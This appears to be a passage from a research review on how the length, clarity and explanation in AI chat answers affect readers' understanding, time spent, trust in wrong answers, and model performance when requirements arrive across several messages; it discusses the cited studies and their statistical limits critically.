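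The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change. Here, for 100 extra words, it is 0.80 for understanding and 1.10 for renewed confusion. At the study's average rates, these ratios correspond to a fall in understanding from 11.7% to 9.6% and a rise in renewed confusion from 25.8% to 27.7%. After the shortest quarter of answers, 16.2% of students showed understanding and 20.8% were confused again, compared with 6.1% and 30.1% after the longest quarter.

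Harder questions could produce this pattern even if answer length had no effect. A tutor probably writes more about a hard problem, and a student is more likely to stay confused by one. In the invented figures below, 10% of students with an easy question and 40% of those with a hard one are confused again, regardless of answer length.

| Confused again | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
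| Easy questions | 8 of 80 | 2 of 20 |
| Hard questions | 8 of 20 | 32 of 80 |
| All questions | 16 of 100 | 34 of 100 |

Most of the hard questions got long answers, which is the only reason long answers seem to double the confusion. Sharmin and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their statistical models don't include a measure of difficulty. Looking only at students who were already confused removes some of the easiest questions, but difficulty still varies a lot, since a missing bracket and a misunderstanding of recursion can both keep a student stuck for more than one message.

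The measure of understanding is also loose. It includes students who wrote something like "got it" and students who moved to a new topic without showing further confusion. Someone who gave up halfway through a long answer and asked about the next exercise would therefore count as having understood. If long answers make people give up, this measure would understate the harm.

Answers with an analogy, a comparison or an example had about twice the odds of being followed by understanding, after adjustment for length. Only 90 of the 1,718 answers contained one, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The finding is consistent with the Gemini rewrites that helped lay readers by explaining medical terms. Encouraging remarks had no detectable relation to either outcome. The answers were not randomly assigned, so these relations may not be causal. If they are, the best answer for a confused student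 would be a short one that includes an example.

### Repeated questions in ordinary conversations

Longer answers look better in a much larger set of conversations. Wang and colleagues studied about 43,100 conversations on finance and 41,500 on health. The conversations came from paid volunteers in the US who shared their chat histories for July to October 2025. Nearly all were with ChatGPT, and the rest were with Gemini. The researchers looked for two signs of difficulty, which were repeated prompts and messages in which users said an answer had confused them.

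The type of request made a large difference. The table gives odds ratios comparing conversations that contained each type of request with those that did not, adjusted for the topic, the assistant and several features of the text. Figures in parentheses are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Type of request | Finance: repeated prompt | Finance: confusion | Health: repeated prompt | Health: confusion |
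|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retrieval | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Learning | 1.80 | 2.57 | (0.99) | 1.31 |
| Comparison | 1.36 | 1.81 | 1.44 | (0.90) |
| Analysis of the user's own data | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.61 | 2.01 |
| Complex research | 2.13 | 1.28 | 1.71 | (1.22) |
| Solving a problem | (1.05) | 2.12 | (1.11) | 1.28 |

Simple retrieval had the lowest odds of difficulty throughout. Difficulty didn't consistently rise with the amount of judgement users handed to the AI. For example, someone who asks what a bond is hands over no decision, but has to take in and connect several unfamiliar ideas. A classifier that scored only about 0.7 out of 1 in testing labelled the types of request, so the true differences may be larger or smaller than those in the table.

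For the length of the assistant's replies, the published tables mostly print an odds ratio of 1.00, which looks like no effect. But this ratio is for a single extra word, and replies can differ by hundreds. Odds ratios multiply, so the ratio for 100 words is the ratio for one word raised to the power of 100. A ratio of 0.998 also prints as 1.00, and it gives

0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

or 18% lower odds for every 100 words. Any ratio between 0.995 and 1.005 rounds to 1.00, and over 100 words that range stretches from 0.61 to 1.65. A printed 1.00 per word is therefore compatible with a large effect in either direction.

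In Wang and colleagues' study, longer replies went with clearly fewer repeated prompts in both finance and health. The ratio was 0.997 per word in each, or about 0.74 per 100 words. Length was significantly related to confusion overall in health but not in finance. The health figure is printed to only two decimals, too few to show whether longer replies went with more confusion or less.

This seems to contradict the tutoring study, which counted a repeated question as confusion and found more of it after long answers. The difference may be partly because the two studies looked at different moments. A fuller first answer can spare the user a second question, but a student who is already confused may be more confused by 500 words than by 300. The number of prompts in a conversation could also explain some of the difference. A conversation with one prompt can't contain a repeat, and each further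 prompt is another chance for one. If long conversations tend to have shorter replies, short replies will appear to cause repeats. Wang and colleagues don't list the number of prompts among their controls.

Wang and colleagues also found that the relation between length and difficulty changed with the kind of text. In finance, longer replies were associated with less confusion when information density was low and more confusion when it was high. The predicted lines for low and high density crossed at 150 to 200 words. In both finance and health, a wider vocabulary was associated with fewer repeated prompts when replies were short. This advantage shrank as replies grew longer, and in finance it disappeared at about 600 words. They warn against treating either crossing point as a general limit.

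Wang and colleagues suggest a "conversational complexity budget", in which readers can cope with length, density or unfamiliar vocabulary more easily when the other demands are low. This is an interpretation, since they didn't measure this capacity. It also fits badly with one result from finance, where longer replies went with more confusion if they used easy words and short sentences, but with less if they were harder to read. The researchers point out that a readability formula counts syllables and sentence lengths, and that a long series of simple sentences may still contain many conditions and alternatives to keep track of.

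Formatting had mixed results. Each additional heading, bullet point, bold phrase or similar element per 30 words went with 10% higher odds of a repeated prompt in finance and 12% in health, but with 22% lower odds of confusion in health. Even after all these adjustments, Gemini conversations had about four times the odds of a repeated prompt that ChatGPT conversations had. People chose their own assistant, so this isn't a fair comparison of the products, but it suggests that word counts and readability scores don't capture much of what makes a conversation go wrong.

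### Disorder in a long piece of work

Chat logs seldom show what users did with the answers, but Lepine and colleagues could compare conversations with the work they led to. They hired 38 finance and accounting professionals at $75 an hour and included 34 in the analysis. Each had up to ten hours to value an invented tyre manufacturer in merger talks, and could use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as much or as little as they liked. Their prompts averaged 34 words and the replies 404. Valuation experts then graded the reports on 101 subtasks, such as choosing a discount rate, and the average grade was 2.66 out of 5.

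Their estimate of extraneous load rises when a reply strays from the subtasks the user raised or fails to address them. Suppose a user asks how to project a company's future cash flows and gets advice on choosing similar companies for comparison. A simple topic check would miss the mismatch because both belong to valuation, but the researchers' map of financial concepts places them in different parts of the job. The method also tracks what the conversation has covered on each subtask, so drift over many turns affects the estimate.

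Lepine and colleagues also estimated how much AI content each person used. They matched sentences in the final report to sentences in ChatGPT's replies, then looked at how much of the report matched and whether the matches were continuous or fragmented.

The main results come from 1,178 person-subtask pairs from 33 people. A one-standard-deviation rise in extraneous load, the avoidable kind, was associated with a grade 0.47 to 0.49 points lower. That is roughly three times the difference for the same rise in intrinsic load, which was associated with a grade about 0.15 points lower. Using more AI content was associated with a grade 0.32 to 0.35 points higher, and this association was about the same in orderly and disorderly conversations.

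People also tended to use more AI content where the estimated load was higher. Lepine and colleagues calculated that this offset about 29% of the loss associated with extraneous load. A cluttered conversation could therefore still supply useful material, but on average not enough to make up for the clutter.

These figures measure disorder more than length. A long reply that stays with the user's question can have a lower estimated load than a short one that goes off topic. Of the specific kinds of disorder the researchers tested, task switching, in which the model brought in a subtask the user hadn't asked about, had the strongest association with lower grades. An increase of one standard deviation in task switching was associated with a grade about 0.27 points lower. Information sprawl, the spread of a reply into distant concepts, was associated with lower grades when tested alone, but not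 once the analysis included task switching. Someone working out a discount rate may cope with a long explanation of discount rates, but an unrequested section on industry trends makes them decide whether to change course and, if they do, find their way back.

Length is relevant because a long reply has more room for new subtasks. The replies had about half a standard deviation more estimated extraneous load than the users' prompts. The difference reversed when Lepine and colleagues adjusted for length alone, so the prompts were at least as disorderly for their length as the replies.

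Clutter also tended to persist, both in a user's prompts and in the model's replies. Cluttered prompts tended to get slightly more cluttered replies, but a cluttered reply had no reliable effect on the user's next prompt.

Quality fell more for less experienced professionals when the conversation was disorderly. For people one standard deviation below average in experience, a one standard deviation increase in extraneous load was associated with a fall in quality of 0.72 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for those one standard deviation above average. The less experienced group gained more from each unit of AI content they used, but the more experienced group increased their use of it more sharply as load rose. More experienced professionals may be better at picking the useful parts out of a messy reply.

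That explanation is plausible, but 33 people is a small sample for comparing levels of experience. More years of experience also went with lower grades overall, by about half a point per standard deviation, and Lepine and colleagues don't explain why. A few experienced participants who put little effort into the task could have strongly influenced the result.

The study is correlational, since users weren't randomly assigned to disorderly conversations. The seven features used to score intrinsic load can't capture everything that makes a subtask hard. A subtask that is harder than its score suggests could confuse the user, lead the model off course and lower the grade, even if the model's disorder did no harm. Lepine and colleagues recalculated their results with 86 combinations of settings, and extraneous load was associated with lower quality every time. The finding therefore doesn't depend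 on the settings, but hidden difficulty could still explain it. GPT-4o is also well behind the models people use now, so the average amount of task switching may have changed.

### Time spent on AI drafts

AI can also reduce how much people write while increasing how much they read. Hospitals are a good place to test this, because their record systems log how long physicians spend on patients' messages. In some hospitals, a model drafts a reply to each message, and the physician edits the draft or writes a new one.

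An early trial at UC San Diego Health found that AI-drafted replies did not save physicians time. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) followed 122 physicians. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that 25 of them got the drafts at once, 27 got them later and 70 served as a comparison group. It also reports that the study covered 10,679 replies. With the drafts, physicians spent longer reading and no less time replying, and their replies were significantly longer. Some liked the drafts as a compassionate starting point, while others found the tone too nice.

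The Dutch study *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) analysed 919 replies by 100 physicians at a university hospital over 16 weeks in 2024. Physicians started from the GPT-4 draft in 58% of cases, but in more than half of those they kept less than a tenth of the draft. The table gives times in seconds. They are medians, so the parts don't add up to the totals.

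| Starting point | Before starting the reply | Writing or editing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank reply | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Draft, less than 10% kept | 54 | 100 | 171 |
| Draft, 10% or more kept | 53 | 74 | 153 |

Physicians with a useful draft spent 14 seconds less writing but took 19 seconds longer to begin. The difference in total time was not statistically significant. A typical draft of 50 words takes about 13 seconds to read at an average pace, so reading it could account for most of the delay. Physicians who started from a draft and then discarded nearly all of it had the longest median time.

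Physicians spent more time on longer drafts, and the extra time went on editing. Among drafts they mostly or partly kept, the median total time was 117 seconds for the shortest quarter and 198 seconds for the longest, while the time before they started editing was almost the same. Patients with complicated questions probably got longer drafts, so their length may not have caused the extra work.

The comparison with blank replies is also imperfect. Physicians chose whether to use a draft, and likely did so when it looked suitable. The system displayed the draft before they chose, so some may have spent time reading it before opting for a blank reply. The Dutch figures therefore don't measure how long physicians would take without drafts. The San Diego trial did have a comparison group without drafts, and it found no time saving either.

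*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. The drafts were generally longer than what clinicians wrote, and nearly all needed editing before a clinician could send them. Measured time savings were inconsistent, yet many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their burden. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that starting from a draft may take less mental effort than starting from nothing, even when it saves no time, though they didn't measure effort.

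Some of the extra text reaches the patient. In the Dutch study, replies based on a useful draft had a median of 54 words, compared with 34 for replies that physicians began from scratch. The 20 extra words take about five seconds to read and may well make the reply kinder. The total burden on readers grows with the length of the document and the number of people who receive it. If a manager uses AI to turn a one-page note into a 5,000-word report, the manager saves writing time once, but each colleague who reads the report at an average pace spends 21 minutes on it, plus the time needed to find the points that matter.

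## How length and explanation affect trust and the detection of errors

Someone who finishes reading a chat answer still has to decide whether to believe it. Most answers come with an explanation, which is the detail that supports the answer. There are two opposing predictions about how explanation affects that decision.

One prediction is that explanations help readers detect errors by giving them something to check. If an assistant says only that a wool jumper can be machine-washed at 60 degrees, the owner must either accept or reject the advice. If it adds that wool withstands heat as well as cotton does, an owner who knows better can catch the mistake. The other prediction is that explanations make any answer seem correct. Instead of following the reasoning closely, readers may judge it by its fluency or by the mere fact that the assistant gave reasons. Explanations would then increase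 overreliance, the acceptance of AI answers that are wrong.

To test these predictions, researchers have to measure acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. If explanations help people check answers, acceptance should rise for right answers and fall for wrong ones. If explanations only persuade, acceptance should rise for both.

### Answers with and without an explanation

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in 9 of those the person ended up agreeing with it.

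They then ran an experiment with 308 US adults, who each answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw one prewritten answer from an invented assistant called Theta. These answers were right half the time. Some were a single sentence, and others added an explanation in a paragraph of up to 180 words. Half of each kind included three links to sources.

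| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Theta right** | | | | |
| Participant right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Confidence (1–7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| Would ask a follow-up question | 71.4% | 28.2% | 34.4% | 12.7% |
| **Theta wrong** | | | | |
| Participant right | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| Confidence (1–7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
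| Would ask a follow-up question | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |

When Theta's answer had no sources, an explanation raised participants' accuracy by 11 points if Theta was right and lowered it by nearly 5 if Theta was wrong. In both cases, people also became more confident, and the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell to about 28%. That could matter because a follow-up question is one of the few ways to look for an error without leaving the chat. It isn't very reliable, though, since a second round of prompting in the earlier sessions led people from a wrong answer to a right one only three times.

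Accuracy was very low when Theta was wrong partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Theta's wrong answers therefore often seemed more plausible than its right ones. This makes the differences between the columns more informative than the percentages themselves.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger effect from an older experiment. Crowdworkers, 16 in each group, judged whether claims drawn from Wikipedia were true. Those who saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation judged 87% of claims correctly when ChatGPT was right and 35% when it was wrong. People with no help scored 61% and 49% on the same sets of claims. Some of the difference may come from the verdict alone. Kim and colleagues isolate the effect of the explanation better, because everyone in their experiment saw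 Theta's answer.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 320 people read short profiles and predicted whether a student had passed a course, or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction for each profile, and most participants also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and an exploratory analysis suggested that this increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. More persuasive language didn't increase reliance further.

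These results mostly support the second prediction, though explanations may still carry some useful information. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge AI answers to science and maths problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Without an explanation, participants accepted 61% of right answers and about 53% of wrong ones (the second figure is calculated from the published data). An explanation arguing for the answer raised these shares to 75% and 58%. Acceptance of right answers rose more, as it did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Each group had only 25 people, each judging four wrong answers, so the 5-point rise for wrong answers could easily be due to chance.

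### How readers catch errors

People sometimes check an explanation, most easily when it contradicts itself. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers accidentally contradicted themselves. One put more than two-thirds of South America's population in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Kim and colleagues found that participants answered correctly 30.3% of the time when a wrong answer's explanation contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. With only three such questions, other differences between the questions might explain the gap. But Si and colleagues also found that when people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason they gave was that it contradicted itself.

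This kind of checking works only if the explanation contains evidence against its own conclusion. Readers with no outside knowledge can't detect the error in an explanation that is false but consistent. Kim and colleagues also point out that contradictions may have little effect in long or complex answers, where readers are less likely to notice them. Theta's two population figures were close together in one paragraph, and readers would probably be less likely to compare them if they were 300 words apart.

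Source links without an explanation raised participants' accuracy by 6 points when Theta was right and by 10 when it was wrong, even though 189 of the 308 never clicked on one. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of the gain on wrong answers. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, which isn't always true of links from a chat assistant.

Another approach is to argue both sides. When Palod and colleagues showed people arguments for and against an answer, participants accepted more right answers (68%) and fewer wrong ones (about 47%) than with the answer alone. Si and colleagues found that seeing both sides raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where the explanation was right, partly because ChatGPT could also write a convincing case for the wrong side.

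Outside experiments, users express doubt fairly often. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used an AI model to classify 368,644 user replies to chat answers that contained something checkable. In 28.7% of the replies, the user asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer. This figure doesn't show whether users doubted the answers that were wrong, and it leaves out people who checked elsewhere or stopped replying.

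### Longer explanations of the same answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether a long explanation persuades more than a short one, which comparing one sentence with a paragraph doesn't show. Each of the 179 participants saw a language model's answers to 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

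The responses came in three lengths. The shortest had a median of 9 words and contained only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Those with short explanations had medians of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and those with long explanations had medians of 64 to 115. The answer was the same in all three versions, so the extra words could not make it more accurate.

Participants' confidence rose with each increase in length, but they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. Participants averaged 0.57 with the shortest version and 0.54 with long explanations, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured no real difference. The models' own probabilities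 for their answers scored about 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong that the longer explanations didn't convey.

Higher confidence can change what people do even if they get no better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a reader gives right answers a 70% chance of being correct and wrong answers 65%, and acts only on answers above 72%. If a longer explanation adds 10 points to both, the reader acts on both instead of neither.

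A few words about uncertainty were more useful. Participants were less confident when an answer began with "I am not sure" and more confident when it began with "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements where this wording matched the model's own confidence. In that subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who had seen ordinary explanations. Even the matched wording didn't help participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, because most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer. Fein and colleagues found that reward models tend to penalise such admissions of doubt.

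Steyvers and colleagues suggest that participants were reading superficially and using length as a cue, much as raters do when they prefer longer answers. That is plausible, but the long explanations also contained more reasons. Participants would have reported higher confidence whether they were persuaded by an extra argument or impressed by the explanation's length.

### A possible middle length

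If short explanations give readers too little to check and long ones tire them, a medium length might work best. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* seems to support this. In its experiment, 24 participants, mostly professionals in fields such as finance and healthcare, each judged 15 answers by GPT-5 to critical-thinking questions. Each answer gave a step-by-step analysis followed by a conclusion. Eight answers were correct, and in the other seven the researchers had added an error to the conclusion but left the analysis unchanged.

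The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into three groups by length. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant would judge an answer correctly, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 25% (13–42) | 54% (36–71) | 31% (17–49) |
| AI right | 72% (53–85) | 81% (72–88) | 80% (54–93) |

When the AI was wrong, participants were about twice as likely to notice with medium answers as with short ones. This is limited evidence for a middle length, because there were only seven wrong answers across the three length groups, an average of just over two per group. The researchers didn't write the same answer at several lengths, so each group contained different questions with different errors. One obvious mistake among the medium answers could have produced much of the peak.

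The statistical model allows some questions to be harder than others, but with so few wrong answers in each group, it can't reliably separate the effect of length from the difficulty of the particular errors. The intervals are wide, and the one for medium answers overlaps both others. They may need to be even wider, because the model doesn't account for differences between participants, each of whom judged all 15 answers.

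The planted errors were also unusual because the analysis was sound and only the conclusion was wrong. A careful reader could find the mistake by comparing the two. Some participants noticed the mismatch, and one wrote that "there is a switch at the end". This check fails when a chat assistant makes a mistake early in its analysis and reasons consistently from there, because the conclusion then fits the analysis.

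The experiment's long answers were only about 150 words, which take 38 seconds to read at an average pace. Replies in the finance and programming-tutor studies averaged more than 400 words, so the experiment can't show how well people spot errors in answers of that length. Its results justify running a larger study, but not setting a product's word limit at the middle of the range it tested.

### Errors hidden by a good average

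Even if the estimates were exact, overall accuracy would be a poor way to compare the three lengths. The experiment made nearly half of the answers wrong, whereas a good assistant may be wrong much less often. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the chance of a correct judgement is

0.9 × (accuracy when the AI is right) + 0.1 × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

For medium answers, this is 0.9 × 0.811 + 0.1 × 0.542, or about 78%. The table applies the same calculation to 10,000 answers of each length, 9,000 right and 1,000 wrong.

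| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 6,435 | 7,299 | 7,155 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 245 | 542 | 307 |
| Overall accuracy | 67% | 78% | 75% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 755 | 458 | 693 |

Readers of medium and long answers differ by less than 4 points in overall accuracy, but readers of long answers accept 50% more errors. Most answers are correct, so large differences in how well people catch errors barely affect overall accuracy. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would be right 90% of the time, well above all three groups, but would miss all 1,000 errors.

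The same arithmetic shows how explanations can seem helpful while increasing overreliance. With an assistant that is right 90% of the time, the figures from Kim and colleagues imply that adding an explanation would raise participants' overall accuracy from 63% to 72%. But participants would also accept 828 of every 1,000 errors, up from 782. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors do. It may be fine for trivia about South America, but a pharmacist checking doses would want to know how many errors are accepted. A company that measures only its users' overall accuracy would miss the increase in accepted errors.

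### Separating length from content

A longer answer doesn't always persuade more. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people read experts' advice on the risk budget for a flood barrier in an invented city. They rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100, then chatted with an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks. Their confidence fell by 7 points on average. Every version of the assistant used the same arguments, but some versions related them to the participant's job or hobbies, which lengthened the average answer from about 98 words to 119.

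Answer length did not predict how far confidence in the experts fell. When the assistant's tone was neutral, the shorter, untailored answers reduced confidence by 11.5 points and the longer, tailored ones by 4.4. When the tone was warm, the longer answers reduced it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Tailoring added about 21 words in both cases, so length alone can't explain why the effect of tailoring differed between tones. Yazan and colleagues suggest that references to a participant's background may have diluted the arguments because those references did not concern the budget.

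This doesn't rule out an effect of length. Answers varied little in length within each group, and the differences in length between groups came with changes in content and style. The scenario also had no correct answer, so the experiment measures persuasion and can't show whether people missed errors. Steyvers and colleagues compared 9-word versions with versions of up to 115 words, and most of the added text gave reasons for the answer. Extra words may increase confidence when they look like reasons but have little effect when they only add analogies to a person's hobby.

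Yazan and colleagues recommend matching answer length across conditions in future experiments. Friedman and colleagues propose answers of about 50, 100 and 150 words that contain the same information. That would be an improvement, but the longer answers would have to repeat themselves or use more words for each point. The experiment would therefore test wordiness, while much of the extra text in real answers consists of additional claims.

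A fuller test would randomly assign readers to different versions of the same wrong answer. One version might say in 40 words that a wool jumper can go in the wash at 60 degrees. A second could add 200 words of plausible but mistaken reasons, and a third could add 200 words of accurate advice about moths. If the advice about moths makes readers more likely to believe the temperature, they are treating length itself as a sign of quality. If only the false reasons have that effect, the content is persuading them. Researchers would also need correct answers in the same versions, to see whether readers were becoming more trusting or better at judging. They would need dozens of different errors, some in the reasoning and some in the conclusion, so that one easy mistake couldn't decide the result. Recording reading time would help show whether people who missed an error had read the whole answer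 or stopped before reaching it.

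## Answering before the question is clear

Sometimes an answer goes wrong because the request left something out. If a traveller types "plan me a trip to Portugal" without giving dates or a budget, a chat assistant could ask for them, or it could fill the gaps with assumptions and write 600 words about a week in July for two people with a hire car and mid-priced hotels. The second response is a premature synthesis, which means a full conclusion given before the needed information is available.

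The traveller is actually going alone in February, has 500 euros and doesn't drive. They have to check the whole plan to find what it assumed. July is easy to spot because the plan names it, but the plan doesn't imply a car until day four, when it includes a village with no railway station. After the traveller gives the dates and budget, the assistant writes a second plan of the same length with cheaper hotels. It still includes the village, as well as a boat trip that runs only in summer. The traveller needs a third plan after spending five minutes, at an average reading pace, on the first two.

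Incomplete requests seem to be normal. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Chang and colleagues in which annotators had to reproduce a complete instruction through a chat interface and passed on all of it only 34% of the time. Models rarely ask for the missing information. The paper also cites Shaikh and colleagues, who found that people were about 15 times as likely as language models to ask a follow-up question.

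### Instructions in pieces

To measure the harm, Laban and colleagues took 600 complete instructions from existing tests and split them into pieces. One was a school maths problem: Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, so how long will it take before he has 60? In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will take Jay to be ready for the snowball fight. The user then mentions his sister, the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60 and the melting, each in a separate message.

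A small model, GPT-4o mini, simulated the user. It had the full instruction and revealed at most one piece per message, choosing whichever best fitted the conversation. If the tested model asked a clarifying question, the simulated user could reply with the matching piece. The tested model received no warning that the request was incomplete.

The experiment tested 15 models on six kinds of task, running each instruction ten times in each format. As a check, the researchers also gave the models all the pieces at once, as a list. The table shows scores for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models, on scales from 0 to 100.

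| Task | Whole instruction | Pieces in one list | Pieces over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Querying a database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captioning a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarising about 20 documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores fell by an average of 39% when the pieces arrived over several messages. When the pieces arrived together as a list, models kept about 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The scoring even favoured the split conversations. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain in the version of the paper published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, that they scored each split conversation on its best attempt, with up to one attempt per piece, but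 allowed only one attempt at a whole instruction.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues compared each model's good runs with its bad ones on the same instruction. The 90th-percentile score fell by only 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points. A traveller who sent the same messages on two days might get a usable plan on only one.

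Conversation alone doesn't cause the problem. When the researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini translate a document two sentences at a time, neither did worse than with the whole document, because new sentences didn't change the earlier translation. Planning a trip is more like the snowball problem, because the dates affect the flights, the hotels and what is open, so learning them late can change the entire plan.

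### What happens after an early answer

In the code and maths tasks, where the timing of the models' first full attempt varied, Laban and colleagues found an average score of 30.9 when that attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. In the other four tasks, the models mostly answered from the first message, so timing varied too little to analyse. Because the timing was left to the models, the early and late groups may contain different problems. For instance, a maths question with an obviously missing number could both prompt a model to wait and be easier to solve.

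Laban and colleagues suggest that wrong assumptions in an early answer survive into later ones, and the lengths of the answers fit this explanation. Attempts grew as the conversation went on, and the last ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the whole instruction given at once. Correct answers were longer too, with programs averaging 850 characters in split conversations and 668 otherwise, not counting any chat around the code. The lengths don't show which lines are leftovers like the village in the Portuguese itinerary, but one would expect answers to grow if a model patches its old answer when it should start again.

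Details from the middle of a conversation are also more likely to be lost. In the summary task, documents arrived in batches. After the eighth batch, 20% of the citations were to documents from that batch, compared with only 8% each for the second and third batches. A budget mentioned in the traveller's second message could be lost in the same way.

Conversations with longer replies also scored lower. Laban and colleagues sorted the ten runs of each instruction by the model's average reply length. The fifth with the shortest replies averaged 40.7, and the fifth with the longest averaged 35.6. For code, the scores were 55.3 and 42.5. Tool calls were the exception, with the shortest replies scoring lowest.

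This comparison is stronger than the one in the programming tutor's logs because it is between runs of the same model on the same instruction. In the logs, harder questions may have produced both longer answers and more confusion. The comparison still doesn't show that longer replies make conversations go wrong, since a conversation that has already gone wrong may lead to longer replies. Laban and colleagues think that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with the user's requirements. The two reasoning models they tested wrote replies a third longer than the other models did, and their performance fell by about as much as the others'.

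Repeating the details helps somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the details were spread across several messages, 76.6 when a final message restated them all, and 93.0 when it received the whole instruction at once. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation. This removes the old plan, but it gives the user more work, and only users who notice that something is wrong will do it.

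### Newer models

Laban and colleagues tested models from the first half of 2025 and earlier, using a simulated user instead of real people. They argue that real conversations would probably go worse, because their simulated user always supplied everything the model needed and never gave up in frustration. But the simulated user only supplied the next piece of information, whereas a real user can also point out a bad assumption.

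The age of the models matters less than one might expect. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted 414 of the same tasks and tested eight models on them, some of them recent. Average accuracy was 91.7% when the models received the whole instruction at once and 55.4% when it was split across several messages. The table gives both figures, in that order, for three of the newer models.

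| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 96% → 93% | 97% → 88% | 99% → 99% |
| Maths | 95% → 77% | 95% → 65% | 97% → 73% |
| Tool calls | 87% → 41% | 95% → 51% | 98% → 38% |
| Database queries | 94% → 43% | 94% → 42% | 99% → 42% |

Performance on code has largely recovered, perhaps because developers have put so much work into coding conversations, but performance on the other three tasks has not. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2025, because Chen and colleagues scored only the final reply, while the earlier study counted the best attempt. The database results also look suspiciously alike. Five of the eight models, including a fairly small open one, passed either 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks. The way the tasks are split or scored may be limiting all of their scores.

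Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of users thinking aloud. In some conversations, the user proposed a change and then rejected it. Accuracy fell by a further 8 points, although the rejected proposal should have made no difference. Many of the new errors contained the rejected content, much as a traveller who said "maybe Seville too, no, let's stay in Portugal" might receive a plan with two nights in Seville. Even two messages that clarified a requirement without proposing any change lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on average, and from 88% to 58% for Claude Sonnet 5 on code.

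*Composition, Not Conversation* (Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) partly contradicts the 2025 findings. The researchers tested models on questions about pictures, sometimes revealing the question in pieces. When they did, the average answer shrank from 86 characters on the first attempt to 57 on the tenth, but a model that received the same question whole used only 18.

The difference in growth may come from the task. A program or a summary has to account for each new requirement, whereas the answer to a question about a picture is a short fact no matter how many details come before it. A travel plan is more like a program in this respect.

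Waiting didn't always help with pictures either. The table compares average scores according to when the model first attempted an answer.

| First attempt, by fifth of the conversation | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and maths, 15 models (Laban and colleagues) | 30.9 | 40.5 | 51.7 | 60.4 | 64.4 |
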